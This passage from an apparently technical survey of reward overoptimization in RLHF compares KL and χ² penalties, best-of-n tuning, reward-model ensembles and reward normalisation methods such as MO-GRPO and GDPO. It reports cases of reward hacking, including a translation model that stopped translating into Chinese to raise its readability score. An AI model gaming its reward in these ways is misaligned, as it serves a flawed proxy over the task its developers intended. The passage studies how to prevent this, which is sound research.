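The theorem suggests a penalty of √χ² with a weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the reward, so a more reliable reward needs a weaker penalty. But ρ is hard to measure. A developer who checks 1,000 responses from the starting model has a 90% chance of missing the mistaken response. If they miss it, the measured correlation will be perfect and the recommended weight will be zero.

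A χ² penalty does block the power-law construction. χ² roughly equals the threshold there, so it grows from 100 to 10,000 down the table while the KL divergence shrinks. This protection depends on the rewards having finite variance, as they do in that example.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the divergence penalty for policies that act repeatedly, so that it covers differences in how often the policy reaches each situation as well as differences in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the starting policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the target value in four simulated settings; higher values are better.

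| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The advantage is large for glucose control, where the ordinary KL penalty didn't improve on the starting policy. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing situations is equivalent to penalizing choices, so the last row only compares χ² with KL. The difference there is 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24. These results support measuring situations more strongly than they support using χ².

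All these figures use the weight that gave the highest target value for each method. A developer who can't measure the target would have to choose the weight some other way, and might do worse.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the usual penalty, by restricting the probability of each token, also rules out harmless changes in wording. They instead penalize a response based on its position in the reward model's internal representation, where they found that reward-hacked responses lie far from the starting model's. They report better results than with a standard reward model in comparisons judged by GPT-4. A possible weakness is that the penalty would miss an overrated response whose representation looked ordinary.

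### Stopping best-of-n at the right point

Best-of-n can produce drift without any training, and Khalaf and colleagues study how to limit it. They prove that as n grows, the average target value has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is too strong because the theorem allows steady improvement. The theorem is useful for tuning, since a developer who has seen the average target value rise and then clearly fall doesn't need to test any larger n.

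Khalaf and colleagues also test soft best-of-n, which picks each of the n responses with a probability proportional to exp(λ · reward), so λ corresponds to 1/β. A λ of zero picks at random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Another method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and returns the best. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of an ideal policy's at the same average reward, and it has only one setting to tune.

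One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with a reward that was wrong only for the top-scoring 5%. With the best λ, soft best-of-n got about 10% more target value than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where the target value rose and then fell, choosing the right n or λ kept it at its peak. Where the reward model always conflicted with the target, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and use the starting model.

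HedgeTune, the tuning method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs target scores for a sample of responses. They suggest getting these from a stronger model that would take too much compute to run on every response. The quality of the tuned setting then depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

### Setting or dropping the penalty

In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still describe the KL penalty as a common part of RLHF. Developers can keep β fixed, or adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value. Adjusting β avoids having to choose it for each new reward scale, but the developer still has to choose the target divergence. Kwa and colleagues warn that this method may be especially risky when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. When the divergence is fixed and the reward is already large, a policy can gain more from making its rare, overrated responses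 more extreme than from improving its ordinary ones.

After Gao's experiments, the obvious alternative is to drop the penalty and stop training early. This avoids running the starting model alongside the policy to compare their probabilities, but requires a reliable sign that the target has stopped rising. The learned reward can't provide that sign because it keeps rising after the target peaks. Human ratings of samples from successive stages of training can provide it, at some expense. Miao and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the share of responses whose internal representations are outliers compared with those of the starting model.

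The argument for dropping the penalty is stronger when the reward is reliable. A program that compares a final arithmetic answer with the known solution makes far fewer mistakes than a model of human taste, so there is less for a penalty to prevent. The penalty would still slow the model's movement towards correct answers it rarely gave at the start. In the three-response example, if the third response really were worth 10, the policy at β = 1 would be much better than the one at β = 2.

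## Averaging several models of the same target

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can follow a reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. Developers can try to cancel the mistakes by training several reward models (an ensemble) on the same judgements and combining their scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k models:

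- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- the minimum, the lowest of the k scores
- the mean with a disagreement penalty, mean − λ · variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

The rules can disagree about which of two responses is better.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
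| B | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

A scores higher than B under the mean, but B scores higher under the minimum, and also under the disagreement penalty when λ is above about 0.12. If the first model overrates A, the two cautious rules, the minimum and the disagreement penalty, avoid its mistake. But if A is an excellent answer that only the first model scores correctly, the mean gives the right choice. Strong optimization strengthens the case for the cautious rules, because it selects for responses that some model overrates.

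*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out a further difficulty with the minimum. Training fixes only the differences between scores, so one model might score every response to some prompt 10 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then depend only on that model's scores for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because an offset changes the average score of every response to the prompt by the same amount.

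### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose that each model's error has variance σ² and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by k, and so its variance by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The table gives the error variance that remains, as a multiple of σ².

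| Correlation ρ | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

If the models have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five of them reduces the variance only to 0.68σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.6σ². Averaging just two models with a correlation of 0.2 reduces it to 0.6σ², so a developer may gain more from making the models different than from adding more of them.

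The effect on the target is smaller still. In the earlier search among 100 options, where target and error both had a variance of 1, the winner's average target value was 1.8. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would raise it to 1.9, or to 2.3 if the errors were independent.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. If all five models overrate a response by 3 points, the mean and the minimum are both 3 points too high, and the disagreement penalty is zero.

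### What ensembles gained

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

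The experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. The ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. A direct comparison with noisy labels suggests a more modest gain, since the ensemble's choice had the higher gold score for about 58% of prompts under all three rules. The gold score eventually declined under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules.

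The rules differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement reduced the decline in the gold score but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline, without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gain from training. When the policy trained on the mean of reward models that had learned from noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, but it grew by only 20% with a disagreement penalty.

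Adding a fourth model to the average improved results noticeably, and a fifth added little. Coste and colleagues found no reliable way to pick the best single model in advance, which would take less compute than averaging several. The model with the worst loss on held-out comparisons avoided the decline, while some with better losses did not.

### Why pretraining seeds matter

All five models in these ensembles started from the same pretrained language model, so they may share its errors. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. For two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, they trained the models on preference comparisons that they describe as human-annotated.

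The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often ranked different outputs highest. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, another model from the same pretraining run picked the same one 43% of the time, and a model from a different run 26% of the time.

Models from the same pretraining run also share some of their errors. On average, a model gave the summary it chose a score of 2.88, while other models from the same run gave it 2.63 and models from other runs gave it 2.35. Models from the same run therefore shared about half of the 0.53-point excess over other runs' scores. The pretraining seed determines both the initial parameters and the sample of text that the model learns from, and fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons evidently doesn't erase the resulting differences.

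The ensembles' results fit this explanation. The table shows how often the selected output beat one from the starting model, using the largest reward models and the mean.

| Reward models | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge here was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it might make the same errors as the ensembles. A second judge, PaLM 2, wasn't trained on those comparisons and also rated both kinds of ensemble above a single model. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of different pretraining seeds only for summaries. For assistant replies, the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly.

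The combination rule mattered less than the seeds. For summaries, the largest ensembles with different pretraining seeds reached 90.0% with the mean and 88.3% with the minimum. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models, whose errors probably varied more. This may also explain why cautious rules helped Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used even smaller models and noisy labels.

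### Errors that every model shared

Ensembles reduced drift under reinforcement learning but did not stop it. Using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01 and scored the policy's summaries with the larger reward model. The score fell by 1.3 with a single reward model and by 0.5 with an ensemble of five models pretrained from different seeds. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more drift than evaluation with the larger reward model, as we would expect if the larger reward model shared some of the smaller models' errors.

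Eisenstein and colleagues also found several habits that ensembles failed to prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the training data had this format, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post.
- On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

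In the summary data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so each model could learn these preferences from the same evidence. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the habit of using lists must have another cause. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to outputs far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models would then disagree little about these outputs, and a penalty based on disagreement would be too small to discourage them.

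Coste and colleagues probably got more optimistic results largely because their gold model both supplied the training labels and defined the target, so any bias in its judgements counted as correct.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat a response's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. In an ensemble of k models, p gives each model's score a probability of 1/k. An imagined adversary replaces p with another distribution q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from p. The cautious estimate of the reward is the smallest possible value of

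average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p).

The algebra is the same as for the ideal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p · exp(−r/β), and the smallest value is

−β · log(average of exp(−r/β) under p).

For large β, moving away from p is expensive, and the expression approaches the mean. For β close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average, and the expression approaches the minimum. In between, we can expand it as

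mean − variance/(2β) + further terms.

If p is a normal distribution, the further terms are zero and only the disagreement penalty remains, with λ = 1/(2β). The table applies this to the two earlier responses.

| β | A, full expression | A, disagreement penalty | B, full expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −11.0 | 1.48 |

At β = 1, the disagreement penalty already gives A a lower score than any of the five models did. A's scores are far from normally distributed, and the first model's unusually high score increases the variance and therefore the penalty. The full expression always stays between the minimum and the mean.

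Using the mean assumes that uncertainty about the reward doesn't matter, and using the minimum assumes that the most pessimistic model may be right about every response. The disagreement penalty assumes that the uncertainty is roughly normally distributed. All three rules assume that the spread of scores reflects what the models don't know, which is false when the models share errors.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's KL weight as β so that developers wouldn't have to tune λ, but their paper contains no experiments. This seems a poor default for the experiments of Coste and colleagues, where it would set λ to 50. Coste and colleagues got good results with λ at 0.5 or below and a KL weight of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses of β have different roles and need not be equal. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical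 error of about 71%, which a λ of 50 would magnify.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation without the adversary reverses both signs, giving β · log(average of exp(r/β)). This raises the score of an uncertain response, so at β = 1, A would score 3.46. The reason for pessimism is that optimisation is expected to find and exploit overrated responses.

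### Averaging parameters instead of scores

An ensemble of five models has to score every response five times. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, cite this extra computation as a reason to represent uncertainty within a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several models and average their parameters to make one model, which takes no more computation to run than any of the originals.

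Averaging the parameters of networks trained separately from scratch usually fails, partly because the networks can store the same feature in different places. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough for averaging to work. In tests by Ramé and colleagues, a weighted average of the parameters of two such reward models produced a model whose accuracy was at least as high as the average of the two models' accuracies, using the same weights.

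Averaging parameters also weakens features that only a few models learned. In a simplified network, one layer detects a feature and the next uses it to calculate the score. If a share p of the models learned the feature, averaging their scores gives it a strength of p. Averaging their parameters multiplies its strength by p in both layers, which gives p². A feature that one model in five learned, such as a pattern in mislabeled examples, then has a strength of 0.04 instead of 0.2. A feature that every model learned keeps its full strength, so parameter averaging can't remove a shared preference for length. It also requires a common pretraining run, which rules out the more varied ensembles that performed best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

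Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with a large language model both labeling the training data and judging the results. A policy trained with a parameter-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. They tested ordinary ensembles, which average scores, only with two models, and averaging the parameters of two models worked better. Using ten models instead of six delayed the eventual decline but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

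Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of a single model instead. They copy its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router activates two, four or six of the others for each token. After training the model on preference comparisons, they combine the eight experts into one with a weighted average. The always-active expert has a weight of 0.75, and they fit the other weights on 1,000 comparisons.

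The merged model scored responses as fast as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long. Training the merged model took roughly two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble. GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting policies. With six routed experts, the merged model's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. With four routed experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

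The evidence that merging saves computing resources is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality. The single-model baseline was weak, choosing the preferred response in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The merged models' gold scores also fell after peaking. When Fu and Xue left six routed experts unmerged, the gold score generally kept rising throughout training, so merging may have removed some of the protection against this decline.

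## Putting different rewards on one scale

Unlike the models in an ensemble, a helpfulness model and a safety model estimate different quantities, so adding their scores means deciding how much safety one point of helpfulness is worth. Equal weights give two components equal influence only if their scores vary by the same amount.

When rewards are added together, an arbitrary zero point in one of them doesn't change how the responses to a prompt rank, but arbitrary units can. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons may differ by many points, while probabilities from a classifier can differ by at most 1. The table adds one score of each kind for three responses to the same prompt. The normalised columns show how many standard deviations each score is above or below the mean of that model's three scores.

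| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Helpfulness, normalised | Safety, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.95 | 2.95 | −1.22 | 0.77 | −0.45 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.90 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.10 | 4.10 | 1.22 | −1.41 | −0.19 |

The plain sum ranks the three exactly as helpfulness alone would, putting C first although it is probably unsafe. Helpfulness scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 0.39 for safety. If the reward model had been half as confident in its comparisons, its helpfulness scores would be 1, 1.5 and 2, and B would beat C by 2.4 to 2.1. After normalisation, B ranks first whatever units the two models use.

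*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more radical method, which keeps only the order of the responses on the grounds that a reward model's raw scores "carry no inherent meaning". That claim is too strong for a well-calibrated model, whose score differences predict how often people prefer one response to another. Ranks would also combine these two components badly. A, B and C rank 1, 2 and 3 for helpfulness and 3, 2 and 1 for safety, so all three would tie with a total of 4.

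### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Scale matters in training for the same reason. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, usually handles several rewards in four steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. Multiply each response's rewards by their weights and add them up.
3. Subtract the group's mean total from each total.
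4. Divide by the standard deviation of the totals.

The result is the response's advantage. Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The effect grows with the size of the advantage, up to a limit on the size of each update.

For the three responses above, the mean total is 3.65 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the advantages are −1.40, 0.50 and 0.90. C is reinforced most strongly. The division in step 4 rescales all three totals by the same factor, so it can't restore the influence that safety lost in step 2.

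In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate how much influence each reward has. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariance of one reward with the total is that reward's variance, σᵢ². Dividing by the standard deviations of the reward and the total, σᵢ and σ, gives a correlation of σᵢ/σ between the reward and the advantage. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

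Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = sum over rewards of (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant no longer changes anything.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English–Chinese translation with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. On most kinds of text, the readability scores varied more than ten times as much as the accuracy scores. In a second version, they added a large penalty to the readability reward for any output that wasn't Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with the starting model's translations.

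| Model | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Under GRPO, the model mostly stopped translating into Chinese, even though that was its task, and its readability score improved as a result. Either normalisation or repairing the faulty component prevented this. After the repair, normalisation added only 2.5 points.

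Giving two conflicting rewards equal influence can also keep either from improving much. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the first reward at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO, which gives them equal influence, left both close to where they started. The researchers consider this the best outcome for two conflicting rewards, but that is debatable because the model learned almost nothing.

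### Two rewards and two responses

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) make a different argument for normalising rewards before adding them. Their example has two responses and two rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1, so a response can total 0, 1 or 2.

If two responses have totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation, dividing by n − 1, is 0.7071, so the advantages are ±0.5/0.7071 = ±0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation with two responses keeps only the sign of the difference between their totals.

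| Totals | GRPO advantages | Advantages with each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, each reward on which the responses differ contributes ±0.7071, and a tied reward contributes nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, the better response won on both rewards, so its advantage is twice as large as if it had won on only one. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that satisfies both rewards should get this stronger signal.

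They also claim that their method separates three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so that each response totals 1. With equal weights it doesn't, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first and the normalised scores cancel.

The full method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), uses the same normalisation as MO-GRPO. It multiplies each normalised reward by a weight, adds the weighted rewards, and normalises the sums again across all the prompts in a training batch. This last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some training runs failed to converge without it.

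### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call external software tools on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on a public test of tool calling.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
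| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without step 4 | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Omitting step 4 would also give (0,1) and (0,2) different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, but here it stopped the model from learning the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The wide range of the correctness reward may also have contributed. When all four responses are equally correct, step 4 scales their difference in format up to full size. Without it, that difference stays small compared with the correctness differences on other prompts.

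Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard math competition, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
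| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO kept more responses within the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five tests. Its accuracy was higher in ten and lower in four, so the paper's statement that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is too strong. On AIME, both methods lowered every model's accuracy. During training, the models reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again in the smallest model after about 400 steps.

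Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with correctness and length rewards. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO and 42.6% after GDPO.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems and evaluated it on four collections of programming tasks. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. When they added a reward for running without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's share of responses over the length limit was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

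### Lower weights against a gate

The obvious way to prioritize correctness over length is to change their weights. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1, lowered the weight on length, and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B separately with each setting. They then tried a gate, which counts one reward component only if another has reached a set level. In this case, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. The table gives GDPO's averages over the five mathematics tests. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 68.0%.

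| Weight on length | Accuracy | Over the limit | Accuracy with gate | Over the limit with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 0.2% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 68.7% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 69.3% | 1.6% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Halving the weight changed almost nothing, and cutting it to a quarter raised accuracy by only half a point. At full weight, the gate raised accuracy by 1.6 points, though more responses broke the limit. Lowering the weight also had a steadier effect with the gate. GRPO gained nothing from the gate at full weight, but its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6% as the weight fell to 0.25.

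Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong. Each answer gets zero for correctness, so its total reward is the length reward times its weight. GRPO divides these totals by their standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO preserves the weight, but training still favors the shorter wrong answers. With the gate, every wrong answer gets a total reward of zero, so the prompt has no effect on training.

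### What training maximises after normalisation

For one prompt, GDPO's advantage before the batch step is

sum over rewards of w · (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. The means are the same for every response, so the formula ranks responses by the sum of (w/σ) · r. The effective weight on each reward is therefore w/σ. It changes from prompt to prompt, and it changes again as training alters the policy. GRPO also divides by a different number for each prompt, but it divides every reward by the same number, so the rewards keep their relative weights.

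For a reward of 0 or 1 that the policy earns with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, a small rise in p then counts for 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 · arcsin(√p). Training therefore maximises

sum over rewards of w · 2 · arcsin(√p), averaged over prompts,

apart from the batch step, which rescales all of a batch's advantages alike. A fixed weighted sum would have p in place of the arcsine. The difference is largest when a reward is rare or nearly always earned. Raising compliance with a length limit from 89% to 99% counts about 2.4 times as much as raising accuracy from 50% to 60%.

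The same effect occurs in small groups. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one answer, a correct one, is too long. All weights are 1, and standard deviations divide by n.

| Answer | Number | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

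GRPO treats the long correct answer and the short wrong ones alike, since each earns one point. GDPO discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one, because fewer answers in this group exceed the length limit than are wrong.

Whether normalising each reward before adding them is an improvement depends on what the weights were meant to represent. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions, with rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. They prove that if a system adds the rewards first, training can't distinguish between responses with equal totals, and they treat this as a defect. But if a builder chose the weights to reflect how much each quality is worth, responses with equal totals are equally good, and training should treat them alike. The case for normalisation is much stronger when the weights are all 1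 only because nobody knew the rewards' units.

A builder can put rewards on one scale without letting the weights vary. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations, and used those values throughout training, which is equivalent to choosing fixed weights. This method did almost as well as MO-GRPO and also prevented reward hacking, suggesting that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. However, the builder needs representative data in advance, and the scores varied considerably between news, literature and speech.

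Wang and colleagues keep the normalisation but reduce the weight of rewards that are near their maximum. They multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a share of its range. With γ = 0.75, a reward at 99% of its maximum keeps 3% of its weight, and one at 50% keeps 59%. In their mathematics comparison, this raised accuracy from 42.6% with GDPO to 49.9%, and average response length from 487 tokens to 856. In other mathematics tests, its responses exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO's in 10 of 15 comparisons. The rule also assumes that a low average leaves room for improvement, which is false if the policy can't earn more of that reward.

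### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that GDPO "remains a form of implicit reward weighting". They argue that conflicting rewards still compete within each update, and they expect a compromise that serves none of the rewards well. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate positive policy for each reward and one negative policy to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards.

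To generate text, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the raw scores that a language model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

combined logits = α₁ · (logits of policy 1) + … + α_N · (logits of policy N) − γ · (logits of the negative policy).

The weights α must add up to 1 + γ. In one test, they were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, with γ at 0.05.

In theory this still mixes rewards. The ideal policy for reward R_k under a KL penalty is again proportional to π₀ · exp(ηR_k), with η in place of 1/β. Raising each of these to the power α_k, multiplying them, and dividing by the negative policy to the power γ gives

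π₀ · exp(η · (α₁R₁ + … + α_N R_N − γψ)),

where ψ is a penalty that is large when any reward is low. This is the ideal policy for a weighted sum with a penalty, so the α's are weights on rewards, and the units still matter unless something normalises them. Liang and colleagues do normalise each reward within its group during training. Adding logits token by token also only approximates the product of whole-response probabilities, much as guidance in image generation only approximates its nominal target.

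The practical differences are that each reward has its own update and a user can change the α's after training. The rewards are not fully separated, because the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. The positive policies all update that model, so their updates can still conflict.

Liang and colleagues trained three models on science questions. The table gives the share of answers that were both correct and in the right format.

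| Model | Test | GRPO | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | ScienceQA | 54.0% | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| | GPQA | 6.3% | 8.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | ScienceQA | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| | GPQA | 21.2% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | ScienceQA | 83.6% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.5% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

PRISM did best in every row, but its lead was wide only with the DeepSeek model, where it came mostly from better formatting. On GPQA, 81% of that model's answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and 28.4% with GDPO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports an overall lead of 8 points over GDPO, but the lead calculated from its table is about 2.6 points.

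PRISM and GDPO performed similarly on tool calling. PRISM had 53.5% accuracy on the standard measure and GDPO had 52.1%, while on another measure they scored 36.2% and 36.4%. Raising the weight of one policy after training improved the quality that policy had learned, as intended. Computation and memory grow with the number of policies, so three rewards require about four times as much of both as a single policy, although the policies can run in parallel.

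Liang and colleagues also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which is closer to how developers train chatbots. On prompts from the Alpaca collection, the average of the two scores was 3.26 for a plain sum of rewards, 3.20 for GDPO and 3.41 for PRISM. On two other sets of prompts, GDPO and the plain sum scored within 0.01 of each other. Normalisation did not help there, perhaps because the two models' scores already varied by similar amounts.

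## When an easy reward displaces a hard one

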